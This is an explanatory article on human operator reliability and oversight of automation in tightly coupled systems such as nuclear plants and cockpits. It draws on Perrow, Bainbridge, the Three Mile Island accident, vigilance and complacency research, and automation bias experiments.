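# Reliability of human operators and oversight in tightly coupled control systems

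## What tightly coupled systems require of a human operator

In a modern airliner, nuclear power station or chemical works, automatic equipment does most of the controlling, often holding altitude, pressure or temperature near a set value for long periods without help. Human operators set the goals, watch the instruments and take over when the equipment fails or meets a condition its designers did not foresee. Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists, engineers and accident investigators have studied how reliably operators do this. Their reliability matters most where a fault spreads quickly, because a correction that would have worked at first may be useless a few minutes later.

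### Coupling and complexity

How much time an operator has, and how clearly they can see what is happening, depends heavily on the system. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the most widely used framework for describing this after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He published it in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984) and later condensed it in an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (Perrow, 2001). The framework is based on two properties of a system, coupling and interactive complexity.

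In a tightly coupled system, parts affect one another quickly, with little slack, delay or substitution to stop a fault spreading. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a component that gives way, and its failure brings down others. A university is loosely coupled because a colleague can teach a sick lecturer's class, students can take many courses in a different order, and a dean can reverse a bad decision next term. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on Perrow's book from a US government patient-safety site, emphasises that a tightly coupled process, once started, must finish within a certain period. Many health care organisations are complex, but by that test only hospitals are tightly coupled.

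A system is interactively complex when its parts can interact in ways that operators did not expect or cannot see. An assembly line has little of this complexity, because a breakdown halfway along stops the work behind it and anyone on the floor can see why. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first stage can cause an abnormal temperature in the second, with no obvious link between them. Perrow lists other marks of complexity: components that sit close together, single parts that serve several functions and so fail in several ways at once, controls that affect one another, and instruments that measure the process only indirectly.

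The two properties do not have to go together. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, hold that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, but Perrow's dam is a fair counterexample, since its failures spread fast and are still easy to understand. The university is the opposite case: full of unexpected interactions, with plenty of time to sort them out. Nuclear plants have both properties, and there the operator is squeezed from two sides. Coupling shortens the time in which a correction will still work, while complexity lengthens the time a person needs to find the right one. Two or three small failures, each of which the crew could handle alone, combine into a pattern that no procedure describes, and, as Dulac and colleagues put it, events escalate before operators can understand the situation and correct it. (Whether such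 accidents are inevitable, as Perrow thought, is a dispute for a later section.)

Coupling is also partly a matter of design. Air traffic control would be far more dangerous if aircraft flew as close together as they physically could. Dulac and colleagues point out that its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, restricting the handover of aircraft between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it causes harm. This spacing reduces the number of aircraft the system can handle.

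### The supervisory loop

In supervisory control, automation controls the process while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The automation acts, and displays show the result. The person notices a change, diagnoses it, decides what to do and acts. The plant responds, which changes the displays, and the loop repeats. This loop can break at any step. For example, suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at a fixed level by opening and closing an inlet valve, and the tank springs a leak.

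Automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. When a tank leaks, the controller lets in more water to replace what is escaping, and the level stays the same. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this as camouflage, because automatic control counteracts the change in a variable, so the trend may not show until it is beyond control. In the tank, this happens when the inlet valve is fully open and the flow can't be increased further. Automation can also fail outright, or correctly carry out a goal that somebody entered wrongly.

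The operator also depends on displays. A sensor can break, or it can work perfectly but measure something only close to what the operator wants to know. For example, it may show whether a valve's motor has power when the operator needs to know whether water is flowing. Even if the gauge is accurate and shows the level falling, somebody has to notice, and that person may be busy with another screen or may have stopped looking at a gauge that has not moved for a month.

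Diagnosing a fault is harder than noticing it. A falling tank level could mean a leak, a failed supply pump or a faulty gauge, and each calls for a different response. An operator who gets the diagnosis right can still make a poor decision, for example by waiting because isolating the tank would halt production. The operator may also carry out the right decision incorrectly, such as by closing the valve on a neighboring tank. Finally, the plant takes time to respond. If the level keeps dropping for a minute after the correct valve has shut, the operator may conclude that the diagnosis was wrong and reopen the valve.

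### Operator reliability and system reliability

Operator reliability is the probability that a person or crew completes a stated task within the time available. In terms of the loop:

R = P(correct action, and t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(decide) + t(act) ≤ t(available))

The time available ends at the last moment when the action would still work, so operators have less time when the plant responds slowly. Under this definition, a correct action that comes too late is a failure, and an operator's reliability depends on the task and the conditions. The same crew may be nearly certain to restart a pump in twenty minutes but unlikely to find a hidden leak in two minutes. A later section explains how analysts estimate these probabilities.

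The reliability of the whole system and the reliability of its operator can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical system, the automation fails once in 10,000 hours and the operator recovers from nine in ten failures, so the system loses control once in 100,000 hours. Engineers then improve the automation until it fails once in 100,000 hours. The operator, who now almost never has to step in, gets worse at it and recovers from only half the failures, so the system loses control once in 200,000 hours. The system is now twice as safe, but the operator is five times as likely to fail when needed. Detecting both changes requires measuring the operator's recovery rate as well as the accident rate.

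A system can be unsafe even when each person in it performs well. Dulac and colleagues observe that employees can do their jobs very reliably while pursuing goals that have little to do with safety, and that accidents can happen when components all work as intended but interact badly.

Some failures happen too fast for a human operator to be relied on at all. Bainbridge sorted failures by speed. Manual shutdown is usable when the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. When failures are somewhat faster, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought, provided that they rehearse often on a realistic simulator and the training covers every category of failure. When a failure runs its course within a few seconds, as in her example of the pressurised water reactor, only a reliable automatic response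 will do. She wrote that if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

### Bainbridge's ironies

That leaves a wide range of failures that designers do rely on a person to handle. Bainbridge's paper is about how automation affects that person. She began with the designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to remove them. Designers make errors too, and those errors are a major source of operating trouble. A designer who automates everything possible also leaves the operator with the tasks that were too difficult to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to helping the operator do them.

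The operator still has two general duties: checking that the automation is working, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it is not. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge drew on studies in which process operators had to move a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators made few actions and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a novice again. Such a person has to wait for feedback after every action, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last correction. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

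Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they learn how a process works by trying things and seeing the results. They don't retain classroom theory without practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that still seems justified: the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and the next generation would not have those skills.

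Operators also need knowledge that lasts only for a shift. An operator controlling a plant by hand has a running sense of what it has been doing and what it will do next. This takes time to build, and Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to do so. An operator called by an alarm to a plant that has been running automatically doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

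Monitoring is harder than it sounds, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for long when almost nothing happens, as the next section discusses. Designers therefore use alarms to do this, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even a perfectly attentive operator cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules if it makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, yet the computer was usually installed because human judgement was not good enough.

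Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because operators rarely have to intervene and so get no practice from the work itself. This runs against the habit of cutting training as equipment improves. Simulators help only up to a point, since they can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She therefore wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies, and found it odd to drill operators in following instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the instructions lack.

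The paper's evidence is limited to a handful of earlier studies and some observations of industrial plants. It includes no experiment of its own and no estimate of how quickly skill decays or how much practice would preserve it. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited it in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*. They used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to look for places where the ironies persist and, as the title suggests, found them. Other researchers have measured the separate effects in experiments, and their results do not all agree.

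### Three Mile Island

In the Three Mile Island accident, which prompted Perrow's thinking, the supervisory loop failed at several steps within a few minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported to President Carter seven months after the accident.

The plant's second unit was a pressurised water reactor. Water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply, the feedwater, boiled into steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which held water with a cushion of steam, kept the reactor's own water at the right pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank would open if the pressure rose too far.

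At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine shut down automatically, heat built up in the reactor's water, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds into the event, the reactor shut itself down, though its fuel kept giving off heat. The relief valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to drain through it. Emergency feedwater pumps had started, but closed valves blocked their pipes, and the crew took eight minutes to discover this.

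After about two minutes, the falling pressure triggered high-pressure injection, an automatic system that pumped about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. This was the right response to a leak, but roughly two and a half minutes later the crew shut off one of the injection pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Water kept escaping through the valve, which stayed open for two hours and twenty-two minutes, and more than half of the core melted.

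The commission's account gives several reasons why trained operators reduced the flow of water to a reactor that was losing it, which are easy to treat as one.

Some indications are what Perrow calls correct but misleading. A light on the control panel went out when the electrical signal holding the relief valve open ceased. The crew concluded that the valve had shut, but the light showed the command, not the valve's position. The pressuriser gauge was misleading in the same way. It accurately measured the water level in the pressuriser, and operators used that level to judge how much water the whole reactor had, because no instrument directly showed how much water covered the core. This method was normally sound. But with a hole at the top of the pressuriser and steam forming elsewhere in the system, water rose in the pressuriser while the reactor as a whole was running short.

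More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no means of suppressing the trivial ones. One operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The alarms surely took up the crew's time and attention, but they do not by themselves explain why the crew cut the injection, since the crew based that decision on a reading they had seen and attended to.

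Their training explains more. Instructors had taught operators not to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they would lose control of the pressure and might damage the pipes. The simulator they practised on could not reproduce a rising pressuriser level together with a falling reactor pressure, so they had never rehearsed the combination they met that morning. An earlier incident at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, gives some independent support for blaming the preparation more than the individuals. A relief valve had stuck open there eighteen months before, and that crew had also cut back the injection. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and was not damaged.

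Finally, the crew believed that the reactor had too much water, although the panels showed evidence against this. The pressure was falling, which should not happen in an overfull system. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was far hotter than the temperature that indicated an open valve under the plant's emergency procedure. But the valve had been leaking slightly for some time and the pipe usually ran hot, so the operators attributed the temperature to the leak. Each contrary sign could be explained innocently, and the crew held to their belief for more than two hours.

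The commission concluded that the accident would have been minor if the crew had left the emergency cooling on. It named their actions as the main factor that made the event serious, and attributed those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Perrow blames the crew less, writing that they did what they had learned to do in circumstances the designers had not conceived of. The two accounts differ little on the facts, and much of their disagreement depends on which task the operators are judged on. The operators acted promptly and as taught to keep the pressuriser from filling, but they failed to keep the core under water, which was what the plant needed. The person who worked out that the valve was open had only just arrived in the control room.

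## Why people miss rare failures of reliable automation

The crew at Three Mile Island knew within seconds that something was wrong but struggled to work out what. In other cases, supervision breaks down a step earlier because nobody notices that the automation has failed. Psychologists have studied this problem through research on vigilance, which began with people who watch for rare signals and have little else to do, and research on complacency, which concerns people who supervise automation while busy with other work.

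### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as a watch went on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a 1993 National Academies volume on tank crews, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Mackworth's participants watched a clock-like dial whose hand moved in regular single steps, and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

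This decline in the detection of rare signals over a watch is called the vigilance decrement, and many later experimenters have reproduced it. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from several laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from roughly 85 to 75 per cent in one laboratory and from around 70 to just over 50 per cent in two others, so people missed many signals even when fresh.

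Mackworth also found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decrement, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about what causes the decrement. One group holds that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can replace it. The other blames underload, arguing that the task is so dull that attention drifts elsewhere.

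Some good evidence supports the resource account, which holds that watching uses up a limited mental resource. Participants rate the mental workload of watching near the top of a standard NASA scale, above mental arithmetic. In one experiment, reported fatigue rose by 120 per cent over 40 minutes. Conditions that make watching harder, such as a faster stream of events, also impair performance more when the observer has to compare each event with a standard held in memory. However, in several experiments by Adams and his associates, participants monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, though they missed many signals throughout. If depletion were the whole explanation, the busier task should have exhausted them sooner. But Jerison found that detection declined from the very first signal when participants watched three displays, and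 Loeb and colleagues found that extra mental demand helped only up to a rather low level.

The effect of the telephone call seems hard to explain by depletion alone, since a short interruption leaves little time to recover. Lack of effort doesn't explain why Mackworth's exhortations failed. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation is enough and that several causes probably operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle. A system designer hardly needs this stronger claim, because the measured decrement is already large enough to matter.

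### Seeing a signal and reporting it

An operator may miss a fault because they could not tell it from normal fluctuation, or because they half noticed it and dismissed it. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, distinguishes these two causes. Each event the operator inspects, such as a gauge reading, gives some evidence of a fault. This evidence varies even when all is well, but it is stronger on average when there is a fault. The operator reports a fault when the evidence passes a level called the response criterion. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and reporting one that isn't there is a false alarm.

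Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from faults and from normal events, in standard deviations. If both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal spread, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. The number c gives the position of the criterion. It is zero midway between the two averages, and it rises as the operator becomes more reluctant to report.

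Suppose an operator reports 80 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal readings. Then z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.05) = −1.64, so sensitivity (d′) is about 2.5 and the response criterion (c) is 0.40. An hour later the operator reports only 60 per cent of faults, but the false alarm rate has dropped to 1.3 per cent. d′ is 0.25 + 2.23, still about 2.5, while c has risen to 0.99. The operator can tell faults from normal readings as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting faults. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 5 per cent, d′ would have fallen to 1.9, a loss of sensitivity.

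Rare faults push the criterion up. An operator who wants to make as few errors as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, should set it at

c = (1/d′) ln[(1 − p)/p]

where p is the proportion of events that are faults. With d′ fixed at 2.5, this ideal operator performs as follows:

| Faults among events | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 11% |
| 1 in 50 | 38% | 0.25% |
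| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 0.003% |

The eyesight and the display are the same in every row. Real people usually shift their criterion less than this, but in the same direction. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied the proportion of targets between 2 and 36 per cent, and the rates of both hits and false alarms were lower when targets were rarer.

A missed fault in a reactor matters far more than a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best criterion for the one-in-1,000 case moves back to the middle and the hit rate returns to 89 per cent. The operator would then raise more than a hundred false alarms for every real fault. An operator who has to stop production or call out an engineer for each alarm would be under some pressure to adopt a stricter criterion again.

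Expectation may account for part of the vigilance decrement. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and found that participants tended to report more signals than there were at first, then cut their reports towards the true number as they learned how rare signals were. If that is right, an operator with years of experience on a reliable plant may start a shift as reluctant to report a signal as a laboratory participant is at the end of a session.

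Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether sensitivity also falls. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline in detections to a shift in the criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor measured a decline in sensitivity (d′). Parasuraman (1979) suggested that sensitivity declines only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions and found losses of sensitivity in most of them, across many kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that many modern tasks are so easy that false alarms start near zero and cannot fall further. When the observer grows more cautious, only hits drop, so the calculated d′ falls even if sensitivity has not changed.

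More recent analyses also consider lapses, moments when the person is not taking in the display at all. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for the apparent fall in sensitivity. The stricter criterion therefore has the most consistent support. Lapses deserve at least as much attention in practice, because making a gauge clearer does little to help an operator who is not looking at it.

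### Complacency in a busy operator

Most supervisors of automation do more than monitor a single display. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, point out that a person operating several drones has to switch attention between subtasks with help from automation, unlike a participant in a standard vigilance experiment. In this setting, researchers use the term "complacency" for checking automation less often than its actual reliability warrants.

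*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) made complacency measurable. Across two experiments, forty people used a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer. In the main experiment, they kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by switching pumps while automation monitored four gauges. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had already described the procedure in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), a report for the US Navy.

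Twenty-four adults each completed four 30-minute sessions. In every ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions moved a gauge pointer off centre. The automation normally detected and corrected them, but when it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. For some participants, the automation caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of the 16 (87.5 per cent) or 9 of the 16 (56.25 per cent). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The automation failed completely in the last 20 minutes of the final session.

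When everyone first watched the gauges by hand, the two groups did similarly well, at over 70 per cent according to Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. Once the gauges were automated, people whose automation alternated in reliability caught over 80 per cent of its misses after the fourth block. People whose automation had constant reliability continued to catch few, and the gap was statistically significant in every block after the first. They improved when the automation failed completely, but did not catch up. In the second experiment, the gauges were the only task, and people detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

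That last result seems inconsistent with the vigilance research, in which people with a single task do get worse. The difference may be how long the signal lasts. Mackworth's double step was over in an instant, while the pointer stayed off centre for ten seconds, and Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detection of lasting signals does not decline. To detect a lasting signal, a person only has to look at some point before it disappears, and competing work makes that less likely.

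The experiment was less informative about how reliable automation must be before people stop checking it. When reliability was constant, people detected failures equally poorly at 87.5 and 56.25 per cent reliability, which surprised the experimenters. But with 24 people split into four groups, they could easily have missed a difference. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 non-pilots and found more complacency when reliability was constant and high. Even the more reliable automation in the 1992 report missed one malfunction in eight, which no airline would accept, so applying the result to equipment that fails once in several years requires some extrapolation.

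Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this and later work in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained complacency by how operators allocate their attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one, operators attend more to the manual ones, to a degree that depends on the person, the situation and the automation. Parasuraman and Manzey applied the same explanation to automation bias (the subject of the next section), where people may accept wrong advice as well as miss faults. Experts as well as novices showed complacency, and simple practice did not remove it.

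Eye-tracking studies fit this account. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that people who missed automation failures looked less at the relevant part of the screen. Two groups of researchers tried and failed to fix the problem by moving the automated display to the centre of the screen, so having the display in view is not enough. Gouraud and colleagues describe an accident with a similar pattern, in which the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 were concentrating on a cockpit light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending.

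### Moray's objection

The psychologist Neville Moray doubted that these experiments had shown complacency. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes him and Toshiyuki Inagaki objecting in 2000 that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals. Complacency also cannot explain why someone missed a fault if the missed fault is the only evidence that they were complacent. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even the best possible pattern of looking will miss some faults.

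A rough calculation shows how strong this objection can be. Suppose that checking the automation takes two seconds and that a fault must be caught within a minute. An operator who checks every minute will catch every fault. If the automation fails once in ten hours, this takes 600 checks, or 20 minutes of attention, per fault. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, it takes 600,000 checks, or about 333 hours. Whether the checking is worthwhile depends on what the operator would otherwise do with that time and how bad a missed fault would be. It may well be worthwhile if the fault could destroy an aircraft, but not in a laboratory where a miss has no consequences.

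The instructions in the 1992 report give Moray some support. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, though they also required them to supervise the automation. A person who looked at the gauges only occasionally was arguably doing as asked. However, the alternating group had the same instructions and caught far more failures, with no worse tracking or fuel management. The constant group could apparently have checked more without doing much worse on the other tasks. This seems to be the experiment's best evidence for complacency in the strict sense, although the tracking and fuel measures may have been too coarse to detect a small decline in performance.

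To tell whether an operator is complacent, researchers need to measure how often the operator looks at each source of information. Missed faults alone do not show this, but researchers can use eye tracking or a display that stays hidden until the operator asks to see it. They also need to control how often faults occur and how long they last, set penalties for missing a fault and for neglecting other tasks, and make sure participants know the penalties. They can then calculate the best checking rate before looking at anyone's results. An operator who checks less often than this is complacent, even if no fault occurs. If an operator checks at the best rate and still misses a fault, the cause is bad luck or an impossible task.

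Few studies have compared how people monitor automation with the best way to monitor it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* partly does this by modelling the best pattern of looking in a simulated flight task. That pattern was the same at every level of reliability, although more reliable automation would normally be expected to need fewer checks. In earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation used a pattern with a higher cost under the model. This supports the existence of complacency, but the result depends on the costs built into the model.

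### Mind wandering

Operators who withdraw attention from automation may have no other work to turn to, as during a quiet cruise, and start thinking about something else. Gouraud and colleagues report estimates that people spend 24 to 60 per cent of their time on thoughts unrelated to what they are doing. The proportion rises when a task is easy, familiar or long. These estimates come from a wide mix of activities and do not transfer directly to a control room.

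In the study closest to real operations, Casner and Schooler had pilots in a simulator fly approaches, the phase before landing, and asked them at set moments what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. They tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight, which automation is supposed to free them to do. Mind wandering also led them to forget position reports they had been told to make.

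Boredom probably contributes to missed failures, since people who are more prone to it also report more everyday lapses of attention. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency leads to mind wandering, because an operator who comes to trust the system puts less effort into watching it and thinks about other things instead. They accept that mind wandering could also make the operator more willing to trust the system. Existing data do not distinguish between these explanations.

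Incident reports suggest that the problem is common outside the laboratory, but they cannot show how common. Mosier and colleagues examined reports to NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System and found a probable failure of vigilance in 77 per cent of the incidents where they suspected over-reliance on automation. Moray's concern about inferring inattention from a bad outcome applies here, because those failures were judged after the event. The reports also omit flights on which a pilot daydreamed and nothing went wrong.

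### Varying the automation and inserting faults

Since people caught more failures when reliability varied, a designer might vary it on purpose. This helped in the 1992 experiment, where automation with alternating reliability caught about 72 per cent of malfunctions on average. If the person then caught 80 per cent of the rest, the two together caught about 94 per cent, more than the best automation caught alone.

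Making good automation less reliable to keep the operator alert can cause the system to miss more faults. Suppose engineers degrade automation that catches 99.9 per cent of faults so that it catches only 90 per cent. If the operator catches 80 per cent of the rest, the total is 98 per cent, and the system misses 20 times as many faults as the original automation did with nobody watching. Varying the reliability of real protection makes sense only where the automation is rather poor or its failures do no harm.

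Artificial faults avoid this problem. The automation keeps working at full reliability, but the system occasionally displays a malfunction that does not exist and waits for the operator to respond. Signal detection theory predicts that this should help, because operators who see faults more often should lower their criterion for reporting one. Artificial faults also allow immediate feedback, which reduced the decrement in Mackworth's experiments. The nearest direct evidence comes from several training studies cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection*. People trained with frequent signals later detected more of them than people trained with rare ones, whether signals in the later test were frequent or rare.

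These were vigilance studies, however, and no one seems to have published a trial that inserts faults while trained operators supervise highly reliable automation. The closest practice is in airport security, where software projects images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. But screeners inspect every bag themselves rather than supervise a machine that is nearly always right.

The method has drawbacks in a tightly coupled plant. A lower criterion produces more false alarms as well as more hits, and an unnecessary shutdown is also hazardous. Operators may mistake a real fault for a test and wait for it to clear. A false reading on a display can hide a true one, so the system must remove the false reading immediately if a real event occurs. Like simulator training, the method covers only faults that somebody has anticipated.

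Even so, inserting artificial faults would help a plant estimate how likely its operators are to notice a real failure. A system that fails once in several years produces too few real failures for such an estimate, but a few dozen artificial faults a year would give a usable one. If the plant also recorded where the operators were looking during each fault, it would have much of the data needed to address Moray's objection.

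## How alarms and automated advice distort judgement

Automation in a cockpit or control room runs the process, but it also sounds alarms, lights warnings and recommends actions, and operators come to use these messages instead of looking at the instruments. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction or recommendation. For example, an operator makes an omission error by letting a tank overflow because no alarm sounded, and a commission error by opening a drain because the computer wrongly reported a full tank.

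Omission errors overlap with complacency, since someone who seldom checks a gauge depends on the alarm to learn of a fault. Commission errors are harder to explain, because the operator knows a decision is needed and the correct information is often on another display nearby. The operator may never look at that display, or may see it but give it less weight than the computer's message. A more prominent gauge would help only in the first case.

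### Performance with and without a decision aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on her work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates performed a simulated flight task. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauge pointers entered a red zone. Eight trials of just over eight minutes contained 100 of these map and gauge events.

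Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It was right on 88 of the 100 events. On six it gave no message, and on another six it gave a directive that the map or gauges contradicted. The experimenter told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that their other instruments were always accurate. Students could therefore have got every event right by checking those instruments.

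| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| No message (6) | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| Wrong directive (6) | 3.92 followed | – |
| All 100 events | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but her results imply 59.) The aided students also followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong directives, and 23 per cent of the students followed all six. Even so, they did better overall, scoring 88.67 per cent across all 100 events, against 83.68 per cent for students who worked alone. On the events where the aid was right, the gap was wider, at 94 against 82 per cent.

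Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about six on the 12 where it failed. The students would have been better off without it if an error on those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one. That could easily be true in a real plant, because automation tends to fail in unusual situations, where mistakes are often serious.

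The students made these errors even though they thought the aid was less reliable than it was. On average they estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who believed that it gave more wrong directives made fewer errors of both kinds. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors, and this correlation was stronger for commission errors (0.66) than for omission errors (0.44). However, they answered the questionnaire after the task, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done. The aided group tracked the target no better than the unaided group and found the task just as difficult, so the aid did not free much attention for other work.

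### Warnings and training

In a second experiment, Skitka tested ways of preventing these errors with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs (a later section compares the two). One group learned that they could verify the aid's directives against the instruments, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

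Only the training about the errors themselves detectably reduced the number of wrong directives that students followed. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six, compared with 3.31 among those told that they must verify and 3.84 among those told that they could. The prompt had no detectable effect, perhaps because it appeared with both right and wrong directives and so did not show which ones needed checking. None of the measures reduced omission errors.

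Training helped only modestly, since even the best group still followed more than two in five wrong directives. Teaching people about omission errors may help less because nothing reminds them of the lesson at the critical moment. Operators can check a wrong directive when it appears, but to catch a missing one they have to keep checking with no particular reason to.

### Professional pilots

Students taking part for course credit have little at stake. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave professional pilots similar opportunities for error in simulated flights. The pilots all flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. The researchers made accountability part of the experiment because they thought people who had to answer for their performance might check the automation more carefully.

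Imposing accountability made no significant difference. However, Mosier and colleagues analysed the results afterwards and found that some pilots reported an internalised sense of accountability for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation. These pilots were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors.

The study does not show that an airline would benefit from instilling this attitude in its pilots. The researchers controlled the demands they placed on pilots, but not whether the pilots felt accountable. Those who did may have been more careful in general, or may have described themselves as accountable because they had checked. The result for imposed accountability is firmer because the researchers varied those demands experimentally, although a different or stronger demand might have had an effect.

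When they explained their decisions, the pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. For example, a pilot who shuts down an engine after a false fire warning might later recall a high temperature reading that normally accompanies a fire. An investigator who asks whether the crew checked the other instruments could then get a sincere but wrong answer. False memories also make commission errors harder to explain, because a pilot who believes the other indications agreed with the computer will not feel that they ignored anything.

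### The first failure

Skitka's students had been warned and met 12 errors in little more than an hour, whereas a control-room operator may use an aid for years before it fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined the first failure after people had repeatedly used automation that worked correctly. They distinguished incorrect advice, which they linked to automation bias, from missing advice, which they linked to complacency.

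Designers have to decide what an aid should do when its data are poor. If it clearly indicates that it has no advice, the operator knows to diagnose the fault themselves, but if it gives its best guess, the operator may stop looking. In Skitka's experiment, students followed 65 per cent of wrong directives but missed 41 per cent of unannounced events, which is some reason to prefer no advice to a guess. The comparison is rough, because noticing an unannounced event and rejecting a directive are different tasks. An aid that withholds advice too readily would also lose much of the benefit of its correct advice.

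### Ignoring a true alarm

People can also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or rejecting it. Ignoring a true alarm is a form of disuse, and it usually happens because earlier alarms were false.

An alarm can be very accurate and still be false most of the time. Suppose that a fault is present in one of every 1,000 monitoring intervals. The alarm sounds in 99 per cent of intervals with a fault and in 2 per cent of those without one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that there is a fault when the alarm sounds:

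P(fault | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.047

In 100,000 intervals there will be 100 faults. Alarms will sound for 99 of them, but also in 1,998 of the 99,900 intervals without a fault, so only about 4.7 per cent of alarms are true. An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right about 95 per cent of the time but would miss every fault.

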